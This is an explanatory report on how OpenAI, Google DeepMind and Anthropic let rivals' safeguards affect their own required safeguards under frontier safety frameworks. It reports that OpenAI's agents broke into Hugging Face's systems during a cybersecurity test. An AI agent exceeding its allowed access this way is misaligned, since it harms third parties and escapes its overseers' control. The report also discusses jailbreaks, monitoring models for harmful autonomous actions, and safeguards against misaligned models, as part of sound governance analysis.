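# Competitor-adjustment clauses in frontier safety frameworks and knowledge of rivals' safeguards

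## What frontier safety frameworks are and why rivals matter to them

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what protections it then requires. These risks include help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI research that runs faster than people can oversee it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a framework that takes competitors into account. A competitor-adjustment clause lets a developer change its own required safeguards based on what rivals do. Under OpenAI's, the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To use such a clause properly, a developer has to know how well its rivals have protected their models, and much of that protection is hard to see from outside.

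METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists the same twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, showed six Seoul signatories still without a framework in December 2025, among them Mistral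 AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI.

Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary, and the law has since taken up part of them. California's Senate Bill 53 applies in full to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). These developers must publish a framework and comply with it. A breach can cost up to $1 million, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it remains unclear what would count as one. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which commits them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate document to meet these laws and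 kept its original policy as the foundation. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document and still calls its main policy voluntary.

It is doubtful that any of these documents firmly binds the developer that wrote it. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the risk-management group SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The frameworks use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" where an outsider would most want a fixed rule. Several developers published fuller versions in 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found "weak teeth", with some versions lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

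### From test result to safeguard

The core of a framework is a set of if-then rules. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further. The level of ability that triggers such a rule is called a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly adds to existing dangers, and OpenAI commits not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model could create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

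OpenAI's first Critical model was Astra, and the company published enough about it to let readers follow the rule from start to finish. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them ("zero-day exploits"). The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records that on 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra met either condition.

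OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. This conclusion required some judgement, since the threshold refers to many critical systems and the published results cover only a few. OpenAI made that judgement itself. Under its framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's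 leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The 2025 framework's if-then rule for a Critical model listed no safeguards. It only required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough. In practice, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls. To stop malicious users from getting serious attacks out of the model, it then trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added filters, treated risky accounts more strictly, and opened advanced cyber work only to a small group of testers. It also added monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions to detect and contain harmful actions that the model might take by itself. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

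Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting its framework because its models are now reaching thresholds that the company mostly drafted in 2023.

### Four kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of severe harm from a model. Developers and researchers usually sort safeguards by the threat they address or the stage at which they apply. A company trying to judge a rival would find it more useful to sort them by where they are located, because location determines who can see them. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's account of Astra and the release-day summary in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

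| Kind | What it covers | Example from Astra | Can an outsider meet it in ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Training that shapes what the released model will and will not do | Refusal of 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes. Anyone with access can make a request and see whether the model refuses. |
| Surrounding safeguards | Filters, account monitoring and access limits that run around the model | Classifiers that detect cyber abuse; restricted access to advanced cyber work | In part. A user notices a blocked request or a closed door, but not monitoring that never steps in. |
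| Weight protection | Security against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Encryption of saved copies of the model | No. Nothing a user does comes into contact with it. |
| Internal controls | Limits on how the developer trains, tests and uses the model in-house | Isolated test environments; an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use | No. An outsider learns of them only if someone discloses them, or if they fail in public. |

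"Jailbreak" here means a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. At the 91.5% rate, the model still fails to refuse about one request in twelve, which is why developers add filters and monitoring. Testing one kind of safeguard also reveals little about the others. A tester who gets an answer from the model without filters learns something about its training, but not whether a filter in the finished product would have caught the request. Users may also be unable to tell whether the model or a filter refused their request, because the two refusals can look much the same.

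A company's internal controls can be extensive without customers noticing them. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a late and intensive stage of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also cut off risky training work from the internet and extended its automated monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

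The table assumes that the developer keeps the model's weights to itself. Some developers publish them for anyone to download. Protecting the weights then has no purpose, and anyone who runs a copy can leave out the safeguards around the model. The safeguards built into the model remain, but they are fragile. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid attempts to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge.

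### Absolute, baseline and marginal risk

A rival's safeguards matter to a developer's decisions only if risk is counted in a certain way. Suppose a hundred groups want to carry out a terrible attack, and none can do so without an AI model. A rival already sells a poorly protected model that would enable ten of them. A second developer is about to release a model that would also enable ten if it were the only one available, but nine of those ten could use the rival's model just as well.

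The *baseline risk* is the risk that exists whatever the second developer does, here ten attacks. The *absolute risk* of its new model is the risk from that model judged by itself, also ten attacks. The *marginal risk* is what the new model adds to the baseline, here one attack. If the rival fixed its safeguards so that its model enabled no attacks, the marginal risk would rise from one to ten, even though the second developer had changed nothing.

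Once the second model is on the market, the rival can likewise calculate that its own model adds only one attack to the ten that would happen anyway. Both companies can then correctly report a marginal risk of one attack, even though their models together enable eleven.

Capability thresholds mostly exclude rivals' recent models by fixing the baseline at a past date. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives, as an example, a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A strong model that a competitor released last month therefore does not make a new one count as less dangerous. Rivals matter at the next step, when the developer decides how much protection the danger calls for, because that baseline changes with what they do. Anthropic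 also considers absolute risk, and promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if it thinks the marginal risk is small.

### The argument for looking at rivals, and the argument against

In the introduction to its policy, Anthropic makes a collective-action argument for taking rivals into account. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do together. Safeguards take time and computing power, and they lose the developer customers. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches, and it warns that Astra's safety checks will sometimes stop legitimate work. A developer that adopts such safeguards alone, or stops altogether until its protections are ready, falls behind those that do not. The least protected developers then set the pace. The cautious developer can no longer do safety research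 on the most advanced models, and the world may end up less safe than if it had kept going. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

A second part of the argument concerns honesty. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real and prefer an open statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also report Anthropic's complaint that under its earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly measures or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it.

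The argument's weak point is its premise that the world is safer with the cautious developer in the lead. Any company can believe that it meets the two conditions this premise requires: that it is more careful than the developers who would overtake it, and that its research or influence makes up for the risk its own models add.

Opponents argue that a competitor-adjustment clause lets a developer weaken its safeguards when they are most needed. The clause takes effect only after another developer has released a dangerous model with poor protection, when the baseline risk is already high and people most need the remaining developers to hold firm. When OpenAI published its clause in April 2025, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors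 could let the whole industry's standards weaken over time. One company relaxes its safeguards and cites a rival, a third cites them both, and each step can seem to add little risk.

Williams and Freund argue that a company that broke an unconditional commitment to pause would face scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and that keeping the commitment would send a credible signal that the danger is serious, which might push others to act. They think a report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release anyway would be a less forceful signal. An escape clause also gives a company that wants to use it an incentive to argue that the marginal risk is small.

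The two sides disagree most about what a developer would do if it had made an unconditional promise and a reckless rival then pulled ahead. Making the promise conditional loses little, and is at least candid, if the developer would break it anyway, but if the developer would keep it, the condition removes the protection the promise was meant to provide. Williams and Freund lean towards the first view of Anthropic, because they already thought it unlikely that the company would pause.

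Neither argument helps a developer that cannot tell what its rivals are doing. In introducing its commitments on competitors, Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether those commitments apply.

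## OpenAI's clause on rivals without comparable safeguards

OpenAI's competitor-adjustment clause is section 4.3 ("Marginal risk") of the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a rival could significantly raise the baseline risk and so limit what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in the same capability area, subject to three conditions. "Adjust" here must mean weaken, because the conditions would make no sense if it meant strengthen.

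How much freedom this gives the company depends on four terms: "comparable", "rigorously", "meaningfully" and "more protective". OpenAI defines none of them.

### What OpenAI has to confirm

OpenAI first has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough by OpenAI's own thresholds. In the framework's change log, OpenAI describes the case as another actor releasing a system "we would assess as having High or Critical capability". A rival therefore can't rule the clause out by giving its own model a low rating. But OpenAI has much less evidence about a rival's model than about its own. It tests its own models using a version that almost never refuses, on the highest settings and with the best supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. A competitor with a closed model will not normally provide such a version. If the public version refuses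 to answer, OpenAI may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the ability or has it and refuses.

OpenAI then has to establish that the rival lacks safeguards comparable to "the ones we have committed to". For High models, those commitments differ from field to field:

- In biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires security controls, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model.
- In cybersecurity, it requires both of these, and also safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) before it uses the model on a large scale in-house.
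- In AI self-improvement, it requires only security controls.

These differences affect how hard it is to confirm that a rival has fallen short. In AI self-improvement, security is the only area where a rival can fall short, and ordinary users never see most of it. OpenAI would have to rely on the rival's own disclosures, a public breach or inside information. In cybersecurity, OpenAI might also need to know how the rival controls its models internally.

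"Comparable" could refer to the measures or to their results. Suppose a rival doesn't monitor accounts for biological misuse, but sells its biology model only to laboratories it has vetted. It lacks a measure that OpenAI uses, yet its model may be just as safe, because the people with access are unlikely to misuse it. OpenAI's approach to its own releases favours comparing results. OpenAI can justify a release by showing that the model resists attempts to extract dangerous help, that monitoring catches abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It also calls its list of possible measures illustrative. Comparing results takes more evidence, though, because OpenAI would need to know both whether the rival's measures exist and how well they work.

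For Critical models, the 2025 framework's only standard for comparing rivals is OpenAI's duty to halt development until it has specified safeguards. On a literal reading of the clause, a rival that kept developing a Critical model without specifying safeguards would fall short of that standard, and OpenAI could then relax its own duty to halt. OpenAI does not say whether it intended the clause to apply this way.

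"Rigorously" suggests a high standard of proof, but OpenAI names no method, level of confidence or outside body to check the finding. The scenario must have "occurred", so a forecast or a rumour about a rival's plans is not enough. In Section 4.2, OpenAI accepts "public evidence" of rivals' safeguards, so rigorous confirmation presumably means more than reading what a rival has published.

Even in a confirmed case, OpenAI may change its safeguards only "in that capability area". If a rival releases a poorly protected biology model, OpenAI may not cite it to loosen its cyber safeguards. This limit matters most for protections that serve several fields. OpenAI requires the same security controls for High models in all three fields. If one of its models is High in both biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI may not guard the weights less closely because of a rival's lapse in biology, since a thief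 would get the cyber abilities too. It could more easily relax a filter that screens only for biological requests.

### The three conditions

Under the first condition, OpenAI must assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The clause requires no outside review of this assessment. The condition limits only the increase in risk, so a small increase could pass even if a rival had already made the total risk unacceptable. OpenAI also does not specify whether "meaningfully" refers to a share of the existing risk or to an amount of expected harm. The difference matters when the baseline risk is high, which is when the clause applies, because an extra 1% would be a small share of that risk but could still mean many expected deaths.

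The second condition is that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to name the rival, present its evidence or list the safeguards it is relaxing. It also sets no deadline, although the wording ("we are making the adjustment") suggests that OpenAI would announce the adjustment when making it.

The third condition is that OpenAI keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to validate this claim. OpenAI needs to know more about the rival's safeguards to meet this condition than to invoke the clause. Suppose safeguards could be scored, and OpenAI's normal requirement were 10. OpenAI could invoke the clause if it knew only that the rival was well below 10, but to drop to 6 it would have to know that the rival was below 6. Nobody has such a scale, and one company may have better filters while the other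 has better security. OpenAI does not say whether it must be ahead on each kind of safeguard or only overall.

Under this condition, the minimum level of safeguards OpenAI must keep depends on the rival's. If the rival has hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could remain more protective with very few, and only the first condition would limit how far it could relax its own. If the rival's safeguards improve, OpenAI's must stay more protective, but the clause doesn't require a return to their original level. The marginal risk from OpenAI's model with relaxed safeguards may also grow as the rival's safeguards improve, and the clause sets no date for reassessing it.

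The duty to share information also has limits. OpenAI does not say who would receive the information, and the framework's general disclosure rules allow it to redact or summarise details to protect intellectual property or safety. Details of OpenAI's own safeguards would support only half of the claim, since the other half is about the rival.

### Who recommends and who decides

Section 4.3 doesn't specify a procedure, so the framework's general procedure presumably applies. The Safety Advisory Group, drawn from leaders across the company, makes a recommendation. The leadership, defined as the CEO or someone the CEO designates, then decides and can accept any remaining risk.

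The group has little power to stop the leadership. The leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without its participation. The group may ask independent experts for their opinion but doesn't have to. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions. No other body in the procedure can overrule the CEO on whether a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards. Changes to the framework go through the same procedure, so the leadership can also rewrite the clause.

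### How the announcement differs from the framework

Many readers learned of the clause from OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement published with the framework itself. The two texts differ in several places.

| Point | Framework, section 4.3 | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival does | May "develop or release" a system | "Releases" a system |
| What OpenAI confirms | That "such a scenario has occurred" | That "the risk landscape has actually changed" |
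| Where OpenAI may change its safeguards | Only in the capability area concerned | No limit mentioned |
| What OpenAI does to support its claim to be more protective | Shares information to validate it | Not mentioned |

The first difference has the largest consequences. If "develop" alone can trigger the clause, OpenAI could relax its safeguards because of a model that no customer has used. To confirm such a case rigorously, OpenAI would need to know what the unreleased model can do and how the rival protects it internally. It could hardly learn this unless the rival or a government shared the information, or a leak or accident exposed it.

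There is still a reason to include unreleased models. Thieves can steal them, and a model with strong cyber abilities can do damage during testing, as OpenAI's own agents did at Hugging Face. But it isn't clear that the company chose the word for this reason, since the framework's change log and the announcement both mention only a rival that "releases" a system.

The announcement is stricter than the framework about what OpenAI has to confirm. A rival might release a poorly protected model when an equally capable and equally unprotected one is already available. The release would meet the framework's description of the trigger, but it might hardly change the risk. Under the framework, OpenAI would consider whether the risk had changed only when it assessed the effect of its own adjustment. In the announcement, OpenAI promised to confirm the change in risk before making an adjustment.

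### A second route through section 4.2

Rivals' safeguards can also influence OpenAI's decisions outside section 4.3. Before OpenAI releases a High or Critical model, the Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under section 4.2, the group considers how capable the model is, what severe harm it could lead to, how well OpenAI's safeguards work, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To estimate that baseline risk, the group reviews other developers' released models that have crossed the thresholds, along with "any public evidence of the safeguards applied for those models".

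Suppose OpenAI has a model whose safeguards would stop most attackers but not the most determined ones. If no other model offers the same dangerous help, the group might find the safeguards insufficient and ask for more. If a rival already sells a model that gives the same help to almost anyone, the group might decide that releasing OpenAI's model would add little risk, and recommend release. OpenAI's formal requirement is the same in both cases, so the second decision would not count as an adjustment. OpenAI therefore would not have to rigorously confirm the rival's failings, publicly acknowledge that it had accepted weaker safeguards, or stay more protective than the rival.

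A more charitable reading is that section 4.3 governs every case in which a rival's weakness leads OpenAI to accept less protection, and that section 4.2 only lists background evidence. No sentence in the framework links the two. The change log gives some support to treating them as separate, because it mentions OpenAI's focus on marginal risk, "including the context of other systems available on the market", before it discusses a dangerous release by another actor. Section 4.2's evidence can also be a reason to ask for stronger safeguards, because if rivals protect their models well, OpenAI's would be the easiest to misuse.

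For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning and any other context about the model's development or capabilities that was decisive. If a rival's weak safeguards were decisive in a decision under section 4.2, they should appear in that reasoning. But OpenAI may summarise or redact what it publishes, and readers would learn much less from a line about other models on the market than from a statement that the company had lowered its requirements.

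### Criticism and replies

Max Tegmark warned of a race to the bottom in the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). The article also quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who took the clause as a sign that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions.

Both men were responding to a short version of the clause. The article quotes the announcement's sentence that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements, but not the next sentence, which lists the conditions. Goldman and Kahn also write that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Section 4.3 also requires that the rival lack comparable safeguards.

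The best reply to Tegmark is the third condition, which OpenAI included expressly to avoid a race to the bottom. If every developer followed the same rule, each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it cited. That would slow the race but not prevent a decline, since the least careful developer's safeguards would still determine how far the others could lower theirs. The first condition would have to stop them before they got that low.

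Marcus is right that the commitment is conditional. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the usual defence of conditional commitments, which is that fixed standards are consistent and clear but could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. This defence is an adequate reply to Marcus only if one also accepts that the world is safer when the more careful developer keeps up with its rivals. Otherwise, it confirms his point that competition drives the decision.

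The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more sympathetic. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), he argues that the clause creates good incentives as long as everyone can agree on what counts as dangerous. A reckless developer would know that its competitors could follow, which would reduce its advantage, and that OpenAI would draw attention to its conduct. He wants OpenAI to name the rival and explain what it is doing wrong. He also wants OpenAI to do more than be "more protective". Its model should be no more capable than the rival's, and its protections should form a "clear superset" of the rival's, with a trusted third party or something similar to check both. Without such a test, he warns, two companies could each claim that the other is the reckless one.

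OpenAI could reply that the first request is mostly redundant, because it could hardly validate a comparison with another developer without revealing which developer it meant. Applied strictly, Mowshowitz's superset test would force OpenAI to copy every measure its rival uses, whether or not OpenAI needs it. A company that sells only to vetted customers, for example, may reasonably use fewer filters. But outsiders could check this test much more easily than an overall judgement about protection. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) calls for common measurements across the industry, which could eventually make the comparison less subjective.

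Mowshowitz's requirement on capabilities addresses a gap in Section 4.3, which compares safeguards but not capabilities above the threshold. He worries that OpenAI could use the clause as an excuse when the competitor is well behind. A rival's model might only just reach High while OpenAI's is close to Critical. The weaker model's poor safeguards could then trigger the clause, even though they are little evidence of how much harm OpenAI's stronger model would add. OpenAI can answer that its assessment of overall risk would account for this, but then the only check is an assessment OpenAI makes itself.

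Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls the section good. He thinks it could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, and he prefers a promise to disclose to no promise. But he doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than the rival. As a reason for distrust, he says OpenAI ignored a commitment in its first Preparedness Framework to have independent parties audit its evaluations. He also thinks the framework is too weak to constrain the company in any case.

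His distrust applies to every voluntary commitment, not just this one. The clause at least gives outsiders something to check if OpenAI uses it openly, but not if the company reaches the same result through section 4.2.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) examines what the framework demands, encourages and allows, and finds that it lets the CEO release models with very dangerous capabilities. If this is right, section 4.3 adds little to the leadership's freedom, because the CEO could already accept the risk of weak safeguards without pointing to a rival. Under the framework, High models "must have" sufficient safeguards before release. This is a weak guarantee because the CEO decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, although the board can reverse that decision.

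### The framework in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published separately in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, has no competitor-adjustment clause. OpenAI designates this document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under California's law. It also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model without further measures if the model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

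This could restrict the use of section 4.3, because the model would still have to pass the test in the legal document before release even if OpenAI lowered its requirements under the Preparedness Framework. How much protection that adds depends on what OpenAI considers acceptable. Its risk assessments under the legal document may draw on market analyses and "insights from other deployed models", so rivals could also influence the result of that test.

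OpenAI plans to revise the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described the plan as a rewrite, as did Axios. In a post of 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" it. The post doesn't mention rivals' safeguards or the future of section 4.3.

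In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. But it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026 under the existing framework, and its post still linked to the April 2025 version. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that it was working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before large training runs. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include a new version of its rules for model behaviour, but no new Preparedness Framework. It is not known whether the revised framework will keep the clause.

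OpenAI's main accounts of Astra also contain no sign that it has invoked the clause. Astra would have been an obvious occasion, since the new safeguards delayed parts of its development and its release. OpenAI justified the release by arguing that its own safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, and did not refer to any competitor. These accounts do not rule out that it used the clause for another model, but section 4.3 requires a public acknowledgement, so a secret use would break OpenAI's own rule. Section 4.2 does not require one, so OpenAI's silence is poor evidence that rivals' weak safeguards have not already influenced its decisions under that section.

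## How Google DeepMind and Anthropic make safeguards depend on rivals

Google DeepMind began with a single open-ended sentence about rivals and later added them to its test for whether a model is safe enough to release. It has never published a list of conditions like the one in OpenAI's section 4.3. Anthropic first ruled out comparisons with rivals, then allowed them. Since February 2026, it has committed to less at the outset and to more if it learns certain things about its competitors, which is the reverse of OpenAI's approach.

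### Google DeepMind

Of the three companies, Google DeepMind has used the loosest wording, in the introduction to version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025). The company argued that some safeguards do little for society unless all relevant organisations provide similar protection, and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

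The warning covered the whole document, including the tests, the security levels and the review before release. Google DeepMind did not say what event would lead it to act on the warning. The lack of a framework at some companies might have been enough, even if no rival had built a dangerous model. Google DeepMind also gave no standard of proof, did not promise to announce a change, and set no minimum level of protection. OpenAI's clause addresses all four points, but vaguely.

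One could read the sentence as a caution to readers rather than a policy, since "may" commits the company to nothing. For the same reason, Google DeepMind could have dropped a protocol and cited the rest of the industry as its reason without breaking a promise.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which followed in September, drops the warning but keeps the argument that led up to it, that the safeguards will reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) repeats that argument.

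Google DeepMind may have withdrawn the permission. It cut the only words that made its own conduct conditional, along with a line that presented the safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively. The remaining text describes how much good the safeguards do and doesn't suggest that the company might not apply them. But the permission may still be implied. A company that thinks a safeguard achieves little unless others match it has an obvious reason to drop the safeguard when they don't, and Google DeepMind still says that it may change its approach over time. Its lists of past changes don't mention the deletion, so they don't resolve the question.

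The rest of version 3.0 suggests that rivals still matter, because its new test for acceptable risk refers to them directly. When a model crosses a threshold for misuse, Google DeepMind considers how well the model's safeguards work, how widely it will be released, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. The company reasons that if those other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the marginal risk of its own release "is likely low".

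This resembles OpenAI's section 4.2 more than section 4.3. A rival's weak safeguards are one factor among several, and Google DeepMind doesn't have to confirm the weakness to any standard or announce that it decided the outcome. One of the company's examples describes a rival whose safeguards are less effective than Google's own. If that were a requirement, Google would have to keep its safeguards ahead of the rival's, but Google DeepMind offers it only as an illustration of what its assessment "could take into account".

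The comparison applies only when Google releases a model to outsiders, and only to rival models that the public can already use. Google DeepMind also leaves out the comparison when it judges the safeguards on models that speed up AI research. According to a footnote, the two kinds of risk call for different safeguards because different uses of a model could lead to severe harm in each case. For AI research, the safeguards also have to cover large-scale use inside the company, where a rival's product presumably makes little difference.

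Google DeepMind allows itself more leeway on security. It recommends a level of weight protection for each threshold, using a scale from the research institute RAND that ranks defences by the strength of the thieves they can stop. Since version 3.0, it can accept less than the recommended level if its measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" of similar capability or risk. This applies to models that speed up AI research as well as to misuse. The requirement is weaker than OpenAI's, which is to stay more protective than the rival it cites. Two developers that both fall short of the recommended level could each pass by citing the other. Google DeepMind would also need to know how well a rival guards its weights, which no customer can see, and it doesn't explain how it would find out.

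The company's reason for adjusting a security level also changed. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it might do so if its model was not meaningfully more capable than widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The harmless record of similar models is evidence that the capability is less dangerous than people feared. In version 3.0, the company instead compared its model to publicly available models "that have weaker security applied", on the grounds that guarding one model closely then brings little benefit. This reasoning holds even if the capability is as dangerous as people feared, because attackers can get it elsewhere.

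During 2025, Google DeepMind gave up a broad right to abandon its protocols and gained several specific ways to accept weaker protection within them. The specific ways probably matter more in practice, because they are part of the routine decision about every model that crosses a threshold, and the company can use them without declaring that the industry has failed.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps all of this and extends the comparison with rivals to a new, lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also raises the recommended security for misuse thresholds from RAND's level 2 to "2+", which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts the new thresholds and higher security level as improvements, but finds the governance section thin and the company's accountability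 to outsiders limited. This particularly affects the comparison with rivals, because Google DeepMind leaves the final judgement to "the appropriate governance function" without saying who that is. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page still listed version 3.1 as the latest.

Google DeepMind measures the extra harm from misuse against a world without generative AI, so a competitor's model can't stop one of Google's from crossing a misuse threshold. By contrast, Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Amazon's, published the same month, counted only help that went beyond publicly available research and existing tools. If "existing tools" includes a rival's chatbot, a poorly protected one could keep a new model below the threshold, and the developer would never consider what safeguards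 the model needs.

### Anthropic's provisions before 2026

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) came close to ruling out comparisons with rivals. It defined its safety levels by the risk a model adds to a baseline, which it expected to change. A model might later need less protection if, for example, defences against biological weapons improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But Anthropic excluded the effects of other companies' language models from this baseline, expressly to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that other models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

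The 2023 policy had one exception, for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. An ordinary competitor with poor filters would clearly not have qualified. In such an emergency, Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if AI would help in the defence, but only in consultation with governments. It would also present its case to the public as far as possible.

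According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024 and moved it to a footnote. The footnote remained in version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025. It applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add only a little risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

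OpenAI's clause of April 2025 closely resembles this footnote but is stricter in most respects. Anthropic could act on a forecast, since the rival only had to be "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that the event has happened. Anthropic set itself no standard of proof and no duty to stay better protected than the rival. It also assumed that its own contribution to the risk would be small, while OpenAI has to assess whether its contribution would be.

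Anthropic asked more of itself than OpenAI does in two respects. It had to campaign for regulation, which OpenAI does not have to do. It also attached the footnote to its procedure for changing the policy, so lowering the requirements would apparently have needed its board's approval, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that advises on changes to the policy. At OpenAI, the leadership makes the decision, although the board can reverse it.

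### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy has no such footnote because Anthropic rebuilt the structure it was part of. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to alone. Its own plans include keeping at least its existing protections, known as ASL-3, on models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include filters, access controls and security measures.

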